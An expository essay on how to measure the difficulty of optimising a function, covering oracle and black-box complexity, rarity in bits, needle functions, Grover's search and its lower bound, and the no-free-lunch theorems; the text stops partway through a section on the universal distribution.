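# Measuring how hard a function is to optimise

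## What has to be specified before difficulty can be measured

To optimise a function is to look for an input that gives it the highest possible value, or a value high enough for some purpose. Engineers do this when they tune a machine, and delivery firms do it when they plan routes. Some functions are far harder to optimise than others, and researchers in several fields have proposed ways to measure the difference but have not settled on one. Deng and Scales, in *Characterizing the Topography of Multi-dimensional Energy Landscapes*, wrote that there was "no generally agreed upon characterization of what makes an optimization problem hard", and attributed the difficulty to the goal, the function's structure and its number of dimensions.

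A machine with ten on/off switches can illustrate the basic terms. The positions of the switches determine how many good parts the machine makes per hour. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings, and these form the *search space*. The *objective function* gives the parts per hour at each setting, and its *maximum* is the largest of these values. An *optimiser* is anything that searches for good settings, whether a technician or a program. An *evaluation*, or *query*, is one trial run at one setting. Many authors minimise a cost or a distance instead, which is the same task with the sign of the function reversed.

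The difficulty of finding the best setting can't be measured until four things are specified: the *access* people have to the function, their *target*, the *resource* they count, and whether they face one known function or any function from some class. A technician who tries settings in random order, without repeats, will reach the best one after 512.5 runs on average. Someone with the wiring diagram may work it out on paper, which takes computation but no runs. A manager who will accept any setting in the top tenth needs about ten random runs. A technician who tuned the same machine last week can set the switches immediately.

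*Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) defines complexity relative to a family of functions, an oracle (the subroutine that answers the optimiser's queries) and an accuracy ε. Each method that reaches accuracy ε on every function in the family has a worst case, which is the largest number of oracle calls it makes on any of those functions. The complexity of the family is the smallest worst case over all such methods. Changing the family, the oracle or ε can therefore change the complexity, even when the function being optimised stays the same.

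### Access and target

With a *black box*, the optimiser can evaluate the function but cannot read its formula or code. The amount of information an evaluation returns can still vary. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) distinguishes a zeroth-order oracle, which returns only the value at a point, from a first-order oracle, which returns the slope there. The machine's switches have no slopes, but if it had ten dials instead, the slope would be ten numbers, each showing which way to turn one dial and how much a small turn changes the function's value.

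With an *open box*, the optimiser can read the formula or code and reason about it. Most functions that people write down are open boxes. Bubeck calls black-box access "extremely wasteful" for standard machine-learning objectives, where the programmer has the full formula. Theorists still assume black-box access because it lets them prove matching upper and lower limits on the number of queries needed, which they can rarely do for open boxes.

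The 3-XORSAT puzzle illustrates how much the formula helps. Suppose the switches control a panel of warning lamps, and each lamp depends on three switches. Some lamps go dark when an odd number of their switches are on, and others when an even number are. The task is to darken every lamp. If the technician has the wiring list, the puzzle is a system of linear equations in odd-and-even arithmetic, which Gaussian elimination solves quickly by subtracting one equation from another. *A Generative Neural Annealer for Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) uses such puzzles to test black-box methods, on the grounds that they remain challenging when the optimiser receives only the number of lit lamps.

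Calling a function a "black box" does not fully describe an optimiser's access to it unless we also specify what information the optimiser has in advance about the kind of function inside. The description is fair for a method that treats the number of lit lamps as arbitrary. An optimiser given the information that the box contains a 3-XORSAT puzzle is much better placed, because the number of lit lamps is then a polynomial of degree three in the switch positions. Once the optimiser has evaluated every setting with at most three switches on, it can calculate the number for all the others. This takes 176 evaluations out of 1,024 possible settings for ten switches, and 166,751 out of about 10^30 for a hundred.

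The target can matter just as much. The 512.5 runs above bring the technician to the best setting, but on an arbitrary function the technician can't yet know it is the best, because any untried setting might be better. Certainty takes all 1,024 runs. A weaker target is a *local* maximum, a setting that can't be improved by flipping a single switch.

A record computation from 2025 shows the same gap between finding a good solution and proving one optimal. The task was to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, an example of the travelling salesman problem. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour of receiving the data, about 0.09% longer than the best possible. The next day he found one of 15,386,177 seconds. That tour was optimal, but the proof took about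 44 years of processor time and was not finished until March. A tour can also be proved close to optimal without the optimum being known. For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports a tour at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest.

### What to count

Difficulty can be measured by counting evaluations or computing steps. Evaluations are the natural thing to count when each one takes a day in a wind tunnel, but computing steps matter more when the function is a line of code. A problem can be easy by one count and very hard by the other. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives the example of finding the largest group of people, among n, who all know one another. A black-box optimiser can query each pair to learn who knows whom, work out the best group without further evaluations, and then evaluate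 that group. This takes only n(n−1)/2 + 1 evaluations, or 4,951 for a hundred people. But working out the best group takes, as far as anyone knows, far too many computing steps to be easy, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for it would yield fast methods for a vast range of problems for which nobody has one.

The opposite case is a *needle function*, which has the value 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. Optimising it requires no clever computing, but with ten switches, an optimiser that can see only the function's values needs 512.5 evaluations on average to find the needle if it is equally likely to be at any input.

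Prior knowledge is also a resource, measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log2, is how many times one must halve the number to reach 1. Since log2(1,024) = 10, it takes ten bits to name one setting of the machine, one bit per switch. In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter use the logarithm of the number of settings to measure what someone learns by finding the maximum with no prior idea of where it lies. A colleague who reveals the right positions of three switches provides three bits. That leaves 128 settings, and the expected number of random runs drops from 512.5 to 64.5.

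### One function or a class

If difficulty is defined as a minimum over all programs, every individual function is trivial. For the machine with ten switches, a very short program can print the best setting and stop, without any evaluations or reasoning. We may not know which of the 1,024 possible programs of this form is the right one, but the minimum includes it anyway. Doerr proves the black-box version, that if a class contains only one function, the best method needs exactly one evaluation. Course notes from the University of Waterloo make the same point using the set of algorithms that each output one predetermined point regardless of the function, since one of them is right by luck.

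The usual solution is to require one method to succeed on a *class* of functions rather than on an *instance*, a single function. *Statistical mechanics of classical and quantum computational complexity* (2010) illustrates the distinction with division. "Does 5 divide 15?" is an instance, and someone who can answer only a few such questions has not solved the problem of divisibility. For the switches, the class might consist of all 1,024 needle functions. A program that always prints the same setting is right for only one of them, and no method can guarantee fewer than 512.5 expected evaluations on every function in the class. Doerr's *black-box complexity* is the expected number of evaluations the best method needs on the worst function in the class.

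The measured difficulty also depends on which class the function is assumed to belong to. Suppose each switch adds or subtracts a fixed number of parts per hour, independently of the others. Then eleven runs (all switches off, followed by each switch on alone) determine the whole function, and a twelfth confirms the best setting. But a technician who does not already know that the switches act independently cannot establish it from those runs, since any untested combination among the 1,024 could be an exception. Parlett's *Some Basic Information on Information-Based Complexity Theory* raises this objection against a research programme in numerical analysis. It argues that knowing a problem belongs to a narrow class is information, and that a theory that does not count this information can understate the work needed to solve the problem. The objection is weaker for very broad classes, such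 as all continuous functions, where Parlett accepts that membership can be assumed without being counted.

A measure for single instances has to deal with the printing program in some other way. It can require a proof along with the answer, as Alpcan and colleagues do, or it can count the information the programmer built in. A program that prints the setting of ten switches contains about ten bits of the answer in its code, and one for a thousand switches would typically contain a thousand. *Instance complexity*, a measure for yes-or-no problems, counts this information through program length. It is the length of the shortest program that answers the given instance correctly and never answers another instance wrongly, though it may output "don't know" for the others, as *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* explains. The version in *Certificate-Sensitive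 Subset Sum* (2025) also limits the program's running time.

### Growth, cases and bounds

A class usually contains functions of many sizes, so the useful measure is how the number of evaluations grows with size. If n switches act independently, n + 2 evaluations suffice, which is *linear* growth, with 12 evaluations for ten switches and 102 for a hundred. Testing every pair takes roughly n²/2 evaluations, which is *polynomial* growth, with 45 for ten switches and 4,950 for a hundred. Trying every setting takes 2^n evaluations, which is *exponential* growth. Each new switch doubles the number, and a hundred switches would take a computer making a billion evaluations per second about 40 trillion years.

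Computer scientists conventionally call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The convention is useful but crude, because an exponential running time can be shorter than a polynomial one. For example, 1.01^n is only about 21,000 when n is 1,000, while n³ is a billion. A single function also has no growth rate. For a machine with ten switches, n is fixed at ten, so knowing how running time grows with n does not by itself show how hard that machine is to optimise.

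Someone who reports one cost for a class must also decide which functions it describes. If the technician works through the settings in a fixed order, the *worst case* is 1,024 runs and the *average case*, with the best setting equally likely to be anywhere, is 512.5. The gap can be far wider for other methods. The simplex method, a standard industrial tool for solving linear programs, takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed problems but is fast on those that arise in practice. Doerr's "expected" cost is an average over the method's random choices, but it is still measured on the worst function in the class.

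The exact resources needed to optimise a class of functions are rarely known, so most results are bounds. An *upper bound* comes from a method that succeeds within stated resources. A *lower bound* comes from a proof that no method of a stated kind can succeed with fewer. Nemirovski gives both for one of the simplest classes, convex (bowl-shaped) functions on a line segment with values between 0 and V. The oracle returns the function's value and slope, and the target is a point whose value is within ε of the minimum. The upper bound comes from bisection, which queries the midpoint, uses the slope to see which half contains the minimum, discards the other half and repeats. After log2(V/ε) steps, rounded up, the best point found meets the target. Nemirovski also proves that every method needs more than log2(V/ε)/5 − 1 calls in the worst case. When ε is a millionth of V, the smallest worst-case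 number of calls is therefore between 3 and 20.

Doerr points out that a wide gap of this kind may mean that a better method exists, or that the problem is harder than the lower bound suggests. An upper bound alone reflects only the best method found so far. For over 60 years, the standard fast method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, took about n log n steps. In November 2026 OpenAI published one that takes about n times the square root of log n, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). It came with a matching lower bound for linear circuits, so only constant-factor gains remain in that model of computation.

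### Where people go wrong

A correct bound can mislead anyone who forgets its conditions. Parlett examined theorems on the minimum computation needed to solve large systems of linear equations when the solver never receives the matrix of coefficients, only the results of repeatedly multiplying a vector by it. That restriction comes from one family of methods rather than from the task, so in Parlett's view the theorems "say nothing about the intrinsic cost" of solving the equations. Parlett also pointed out that a theorem on computing eigenvalues (characteristic numbers of a matrix) concerned finding any one of them, whereas people who compute eigenvalues usually want the largest, the smallest or those in a given range.

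Another mistake is to treat the running time of one method as the difficulty of the problem. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. That is plausible for a machine that checks all 2.6 × 10^19 round trips at about 800 million per second. But the shortest route can be found without checking every trip, as it was for the 81,998 stops of the Korean tour. *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021) uses the lamp puzzles because methods that flip switches, singly or in clusters, should take exponential time on them, while Gaussian elimination solves the same equations in polynomial time.

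Even within one family of methods, a problem's size is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. By the University of Waterloo's rough estimates, proving that a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments was the shortest possible took 97 years of processor time, more than twice as long as the larger Korean problem. The team changed its strategy between the two problems, and it left open whether the new strategy was better or just happened to suit the Korean map.

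The table pairs the questions people ask about difficulty with the kind of measure that can answer each.

| Question | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| How rare is a good enough input? | The share of the search space that meets the target, often in bits |
| How many evaluations must any method make on a class of black boxes? | Black-box complexity, or bounds on it |
| How many queries must any method make when it also receives slopes? | Oracle complexity at a stated accuracy |
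| How hard is this one function, given its formula? | Program length and running time, with a proof of the answer |
| How does the computing work grow across a class of open boxes? | Computational complexity, such as NP-hardness |
| What can a limited sample or the code suggest about this function? | Statistical estimates and features of the code |
| How hard is this function for the optimisers now available? | Test runs that record the cost of reaching the target |

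## The baseline: how rare a good enough answer is

The simplest way to optimise a function is to try inputs at random, and every other method should be judged against it. Let p be the fraction of inputs that meet the target. If the draws are independent, random search takes 1/p draws on average to find one of these inputs. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1−p)^n, since (1−p)^n is the chance that all n draws miss. For the manager who will accept any machine setting in the top tenth, p is 0.1 and the average is ten draws. However, ten draws succeed only 65% of the time, and it takes 29 draws to have a 95% chance of success. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws.

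The size of the search space doesn't appear in these formulas. Finding a setting in the top tenth takes ten draws on average whether the machine has ten switches or a hundred. Size matters when the target is a fixed number of inputs, such as the single best one, because each new switch then halves p. Avoiding repeats halves the average wait for the single best setting, but it makes almost no difference to the manager.

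### Rarity in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), turned this fraction into a measure of what an optimiser has achieved. The score in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank, by preference, at least as high as the one the optimiser reached. The best of 1,024 settings scores 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. Finding an outcome worth at least b bits takes 2^b random draws on average, so each extra bit doubles the number of draws needed.

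Yudkowsky wanted the score to indicate whether an optimiser had been at work. In his follow-up, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the score represents how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser. A commenter objected that a surprising outcome is not enough to show that an optimiser was at work, because if any optimiser present would have reached at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that there wasn't one.

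Random guessing also scores about 1.4 bits on average in a large search space where no two inputs share a value. The fraction u of inputs at least as good as a random draw is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of −ln u is 1. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts this to bits.

The best of n draws has the smallest u, so it has the largest −ln u. Each −ln u behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts 1 year on average and is no more likely to fail when old than when new. With n bulbs burning, the first fails after 1/n of a year on average, the next after a further 1/(n−1), and so on, so the last fails after an average of H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n years. The best of n random draws therefore scores H_n/ln 2 bits on average, or 10.8 bits for a thousand draws and 20.8 for a million.

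For large n, the baseline is close to log2(n) + 0.83 bits, so doubling the number of draws adds only one bit. An optimiser that reaches 20 bits after a million evaluations has done slightly worse than random guessing, which averages about 20.8 bits. The chance that n random draws score at least ten bits more than log2(n) is only about one in a thousand. Ties lower the baseline. On a needle function with 1,024 inputs, one random draw scores 0.01 bits on average, because the 1,023 inputs with the value 0 tie and score 0 bits.

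Yudkowsky's score does not adjust for the number of evaluations. Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's first post, pointed out that the "best" algorithm by such a measure is usually exhaustive search. The post had suggested dividing the score by the resources used, but this favours optimisers that stop early. Random search scores 1.4 bits per evaluation with one draw, but only about 0.01 with a thousand. Comparing an optimiser's score with H_n/ln 2 at the same number of evaluations avoids this problem. In a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the score already accounts for resources such as memory and processor cycles. That can be true only if the preferences rank whole states of the world, including the resources left over. An objective function that ranks switch settings does not include those resources.

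### Choosing the baseline

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, and it doesn't work if there are infinitely many. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several alternatives. One replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimiser. A score of two bits then means that the default would have done at least as well one time in four. If an action has uncertain results, its score is the average over the outcomes it might produce.

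The score depends on the default distribution that random search draws from. Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 1 to 1,000, and the machine works well only when the dial is between 1 and 10. If random search draws evenly from the whole range, 0.9% of draws succeed, so the target is 6.8 bits rare and takes 111 draws on average to hit. If the function stays the same but random search is equally likely to draw from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, a third of draws succeed, so the target is 1.6 bits rare and takes three draws on average.

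One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was basically the entire problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but a default distribution that reflects this must already contain most of what we wanted to know about difficulty. This objection is serious for anyone who wants a single scale for all optimisers. It matters less for assessing one function, because the default can be the distribution that random search draws from, as long as the assessor states it.

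*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* makes the default distribution part of the definition. It defines "work" as the score at the end minus the score at the start, so the optimiser gets no credit for a good starting point. If a technician takes over a machine already in the top quarter of settings (2 bits) and finds the best of 1,024 settings (10 bits), the work is 8 bits. The default can also include the effects of other optimisers. To measure what a program adds to a team of engineers, one can use the distribution of results the team would reach alone as the default.

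All of these scores depend only on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another. Suppose a machine can make 0, 90 or 100 parts per hour, each equally likely by default. An action that guarantees 90 scores log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A coin toss between 0 and 100 scores 0.79 bits on average, although it yields an average of only 50 parts per hour.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by weighting outcomes by their value, measured from the worst possible outcome. The score is again minus a logarithm, this time of the fraction of the default's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. This doesn't work well. In the example, 90 parts per hour scores zero bits, because the only worse outcome contributes nothing to the total, and it would still score zero if the middle outcome were 10 parts instead of 90. The score also depends on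 the worst outcome even if that outcome has no chance of happening. According to the post, adding an impossible but terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. By the definition above, it instead moves the score back towards the one that uses only the ranking of outcomes and not their values.

The post also covers John Wentworth's proposal to convert values into probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to its value. Maximising the expected value is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. But the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected values, so it depends on the units. Measuring output in parts per day instead of parts per hour multiplies that difference by 24. Since none of these repairs succeeds, it is safer to report the rarity of a target in bits and the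 value gained separately.

### Why a rare answer can be easy to find

The rarity of a good enough answer sets an upper limit on the average number of evaluations needed to find one. If a random input succeeds with probability p, and successes can be recognised, random sampling takes 1/p evaluations on average. Rarity sets no similar lower limit, as two functions on 100 bits show. Each has a single best input, so both targets are 100 bits rare. The first is *OneMax*, whose value is the number of 1s in the input. A method that flips each bit with a chance of one in a hundred, and keeps the result unless the value falls, finds the best input in about a thousand evaluations. The second is a needle function, which has the same value everywhere except at its best input, whose location is unknown. Finding that input takes about 2^99 evaluations on average, or 20 trillion years at a billion per second.

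The AI researcher Shane Legg raised this objection under Yudkowsky's first post. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the values slope towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the values give no guidance. Another commenter suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones so that their targets could be compared. Legg replied that sorting all the inputs by value would make a hard space easy, but doing so would already solve the problem.

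Yudkowsky agreed that the score doesn't reflect difficulty and argued that it shouldn't, because how hard a problem seems depends on who is solving it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, made one long effort and could then win games at the press of a button. The computer still had to find good moves in every game, so Yudkowsky would compare Kasparov with the computer and not with its programmers. Yudkowsky also suggested accounting for difficulty by giving more of the default probability to the inputs that a particular searcher would try first, so that an obvious solution is no longer rare. Legg was not persuaded, because a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score on an easy function, and Legg saw no reasonable sense in which that makes it a powerful mind.

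The argument came up again in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, where one person felt that climbing a single hill should count for less than finding the highest of many peaks. Yudkowsky replied that researchers had recently built a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard starting position. If a problem that a simple procedure can solve requires no optimisation power, he wrote, then neither does checkers, since the program solves it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He meant this as a reason to reject the premise, but some readers took it literally. A later comment clarified that the program is the most powerful possible optimiser for checkers from that position, though perhaps not the most efficient.

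Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two consecutive bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, yet the song is harder to produce, because a few lines of code can print the same bit ten million times. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people can see the short program that solves it. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random outputs to a black box and learn whether they passed.

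I find the reply right about black boxes of that kind, where an evaluation reveals only success or failure.

Rarity determines difficulty there, but a rare answer may be easy to find if partly correct answers get partial credit, as in OneMax, or if the optimiser can read a description of the task.

### The needle function

A needle function returns 0 at every input except one, the needle. Until the optimiser finds the needle, each evaluation shows only that it isn't at that input. Any method that avoids repeats therefore works through a list of the inputs in some order. If the needle is equally likely to be at any of the N inputs, its average position in the list is (N+1)/2. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives this as the expected number of evaluations for every optimiser.

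With m maxima, the expected number of evaluations is (N+1)/(m+1), a result that Everitt and colleagues take from Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. The maxima split the other N − m inputs on the list into m + 1 gaps, counting those before the first maximum and after the last. In a random order, each gap has an average length of (N−m)/(m+1), and the first maximum comes right after the first gap. With ten switches, having four best settings instead of one cuts the average from 512.5 evaluations to 205. The formula holds even if the other inputs have many different values, as long as every rearrangement of the values among the inputs is equally likely.

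### Grover's algorithm and its limit

A quantum computer can find the needle with far fewer queries. Grover's *Quantum Mechanics helps in searching for a needle in a haystack* (1997) describes a method that needs a number of queries proportional to √N. The computer holds all N inputs in a *superposition* that gives each input a number called an *amplitude*. Measuring the computer produces one input, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. For ten switches that is 1/32, so measuring immediately would find the needle with a probability of one in 1,024.

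In each step of the algorithm, a query first flips the sign of the needle's amplitude, from 1/32 to −1/32, and leaves the others unchanged. The computer then reflects every amplitude about their average, so that one below the average ends up the same distance above it. The other amplitudes are close to the average and barely move. The needle's amplitude goes from about 2/32 below the average to about 2/32 above it, ending at roughly 3/32. This one step raises the chance of finding the needle from 0.1% to 0.9%. Early steps each add about 2/√N to the needle's amplitude, which is why the total number of steps grows with √N rather than N.

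Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996) show in *Tight bounds on quantum searching* that success is almost certain after about (π/4)√N steps. For ten switches this is 25 steps, with a 99.9% chance of success. For N = 2^20, or about a million inputs, it is 804 steps, while an ordinary computer needs about 524,000 evaluations on average. Extra steps shrink the needle's amplitude again, so running for twice as long leaves almost no chance of success. With t needles the right number is about (π/4)√(N/t). Someone who runs 804 steps expecting one needle when there are four has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding any. Boyer and colleagues therefore choose the number of steps at random from a range that widens after each failure, which keeps the expected total proportional to √(N/t) even when t is unknown.

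No quantum method can do essentially better. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate as Grover's upper bound. Dohotaru and Høyer (2008), in *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem*, give a short proof of the exact limit. They compare a method's run on a needle function with its run on a function that is 0 everywhere. Both runs begin in the same state, and the angle between their states measures how well a measurement can tell them apart. The proof then has three steps:

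- A query can separate the two runs only through the amplitude on the needle. The squares of all the amplitudes sum to at most 1, so they cannot all be large. Averaged over the N possible positions of the needle, one query widens the angle by at most 2Θ, where sin Θ = 1/√N.
- These increases at most add up, so after T queries the average angle is at most 2TΘ.
- To name the needle with probability P, the method needs an average final angle of at least Φ − Θ, where sin²Φ = P.

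Together these give T ≥ (Φ − Θ)/2Θ. For ten switches and a 99.9% chance of success, the bound is 25 queries, exactly what Grover's algorithm uses. A classical method with 25 queries and a guess would find the needle only 2.5% of the time. Most earlier proofs had not ruled out a method that was, say, 10% faster. Zalka did so in 1999, and Dohotaru and Høyer reach the same conclusion with elementary mathematics.

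Grover's quantum search algorithm halves the exponent in the number of steps, so finding the one good setting of a hundred switches takes about 9 × 10^14 steps. At a billion steps per second, that is ten days instead of 20 trillion years. With two hundred switches, it is about 30 trillion years. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) uses the lower bound on quantum search to correct the popular idea that a quantum computer can solve hard problems quickly by trying every solution at once. The bound does not rule out faster quantum methods for functions with structure to exploit.

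These figures also count queries, not the time each one takes. *Is Quantum Search Practical?* (2004) points out that if the queries are slow enough, Grover's algorithm can take nearly as long as an exhaustive search on an ordinary computer. The algorithm must also compete with conventional methods that run in parallel or exploit the problem's structure.

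## Why no method beats guessing without assumptions

On needle functions, every method that avoids repeats takes the same average number of evaluations. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that such methods also have the same average performance as random search when every function from a finite search space to a finite set of values is equally likely. Under this assumption, hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring input, finds high values no faster on average than hill descending, which keeps moving to the worst.

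The theorem covers any optimiser that chooses each new input from those it has not yet tried, using only the values found so far. Performance can be any measure computed from the sequence of values, such as the best value after ten evaluations or the number of evaluations needed to reach the maximum. Repeat evaluations and computing time don't count.

### The proof in eight functions

The smallest interesting case has three inputs, A, B and C, and two possible values, 0 and 1, which makes 2^3 = 8 functions. For each function, the table lists the values that three methods get, in the order they get them. The first two methods each follow a fixed order. The third is adaptive. It starts at B, then goes to A if the value at B was 1 and to C if it was 0.

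| Values at A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 100 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 | 100 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 010 | 001 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each column contains all eight possible sequences exactly once. This happens with any method, because someone who knows the method's rule can work out the function from the sequence. The first value belongs to the method's first input, that value determines the second input, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same sequence, and since there are as many sequences as functions, each sequence must appear exactly once.

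There are twelve deterministic methods for three inputs, and all twelve produce the same list of results in a different order, so any average over the list is the same. Of the seven functions that contain a 1, every method finds a 1 on the first evaluation for four, on the second for two and on the third for one, an average of about 1.6 evaluations. A randomised method picks among the deterministic ones by chance, so it has the same average. The same counting works for any finite number of inputs and values.

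Two orders with equal averages can still differ on individual functions. On the function 001, the order C, A, B finds a 1 two evaluations sooner than A, B, C. The order A, B, C never wins by two, but it makes up the difference by winning by one on three functions (010, 100 and 110), while C, A, B wins by one only on 011. Someone who mainly fears a bad loss to a rival method could therefore prefer C, A, B.

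### The exact conditions

Methods can also tie on smaller classes of functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, if all functions in a class are equally likely, methods tie under every measure of performance exactly when the class is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives a function in the class. The three needle functions 100, 010 and 001 form such a class. Without 001, the class is no longer closed, and checking the inputs in the order A, B, C finds the needle in 1.5 evaluations on average, while the order C, A, B takes 2.5.

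Closed classes are rare. The eight functions in the table fall into four blocks, according to how many 1s they contain, and a class is closed only if it consists of whole blocks. So 15 of the 255 non-empty classes are closed. Igel and Toussaint derive the general formula in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With eight inputs instead of three, only 511 of about 10^77 classes are closed.

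*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) extends the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All methods tie under every measure if and only if the distribution is *block-uniform*, which means that any two functions with the same values in a different arrangement have the same probability. The function 111 may be far more likely than 001, but 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely. The distribution can therefore give information about how many good inputs there are, but not about where they are.

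In an earlier paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint prove that all methods score the same on average under every measure of performance only if each function is as likely as its shuffled copies. Suppose a function f is more likely than g, a shuffled copy of it. They compare a method that tries the inputs in a fixed order with one that tries them in the correspondingly shuffled order, so the second method gets the same sequence of values on g as the first gets on f. If the measure of performance gives one point for that sequence and nothing for any other, the first method scores higher on average because f is more likely than g.

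That measure is artificial, and a class can violate the condition without making the maximum any faster to find. Igel and Toussaint therefore claim only that a "Free Appetizer" is possible. Everitt and colleagues add that exploiting a difference may require an adaptive method. Suppose the values at A, B and C are 2, 1, 0 or 0, 2, 1 or 1, 0, 2, each with probability one third. Every fixed order takes two evaluations on average to find the 2. But if an adaptive optimiser starts at A, a 0 there means the 2 is at B and a 1 means it is at C, so the average falls to 5/3.

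Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested all 24 fixed search orders on the 16 functions from four inputs to {0,1}. The orders tied on the full set but not on new test sets that Sroka made by adding and subtracting the same functions, so even a simple change to a benchmark can favour some methods over others.

### Why real problems rarely meet the conditions

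Most real objective functions have some regularity that shuffling would destroy. Suppose a machine's output ranges from 0 to 100 parts per hour, and flipping one switch never changes it by more than 20. Shuffling the outputs among the settings can put the highest output one flip away from the lowest, a jump of 100, so the class of such machines is not closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint prove the same for any limit on steepness below the full range of values, and for any limit on the number of local minima below the largest number possible.

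The theorem can also fail for other reasons. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) explains that many practical methods revisit inputs, which breaks the symmetry. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) adds that classes of continuous functions cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether the theorem holds for infinite and continuous domains depends on how one generalises it.

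So the theorem gives no reason to think random guessing is as good as any other method for tuning a real machine. It also doesn't measure how hard any particular function is, because it concerns only averages.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that an optimiser's advantage has to come from assumptions about the function. Wolpert and Macready warn that the existence of structure doesn't by itself justify choosing a particular method. The structure has to be known and reflected in the method, since a method built for gentle slopes can do worse than random search on functions with some other regularity. Experience with earlier problems can't replace these assumptions by itself. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) applies the same counting argument to a series of prediction problems. Without some prior assumption, every possible next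 function remains equally compatible with all the functions seen so far.

A language model used as an optimiser brings such assumptions from its training. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the structure of a solution and a solver tunes the numbers in it. The paper acknowledges that this method can't outperform others on all functions. It predicts an advantage where a good structure resembles something in the training data and tuning the numbers makes a real difference, and it reports ties on some test functions where there was little to gain from tuning.

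### Weighting functions by simplicity

Treating all functions as equally likely means assuming that the function is almost certainly noise. Theorists make this precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a string of a million 1s, which takes only a few words to describe, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably take about a million bits. For an objective function f, K(f|X,Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the value of f at every input, given the search space X and the set of possible values Y.

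Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No program can compute K for every object, but counting the possible programs shows that K is close to its maximum for most functions. Suppose a machine has ten switches and either works or fails at each setting. A table of its results takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than one in a million such tables have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table, provided the programs form a *prefix code*, in which no program is the beginning of another.

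Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the *universal distribution*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction:

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f|X,Y))

Here c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional bit of complexity halves a function's probability, so a function with a 30-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as one with a 40-bit program. Writing a program by coin tosses and running it gives the same distribution, up to a constant factor. The argument for using this distribution is that, if an unknown program generated the objective function, it is more natural to spread belief evenly over programs than over functions. The distribution also favours regular functions without singling out one kind of regularity, such as smoothness.

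### Some methods now beat others

Everitt and colleagues first prove that methods no longer tie under the universal distribution if the search space is large enough. The proof compares two needle functions on N inputs:

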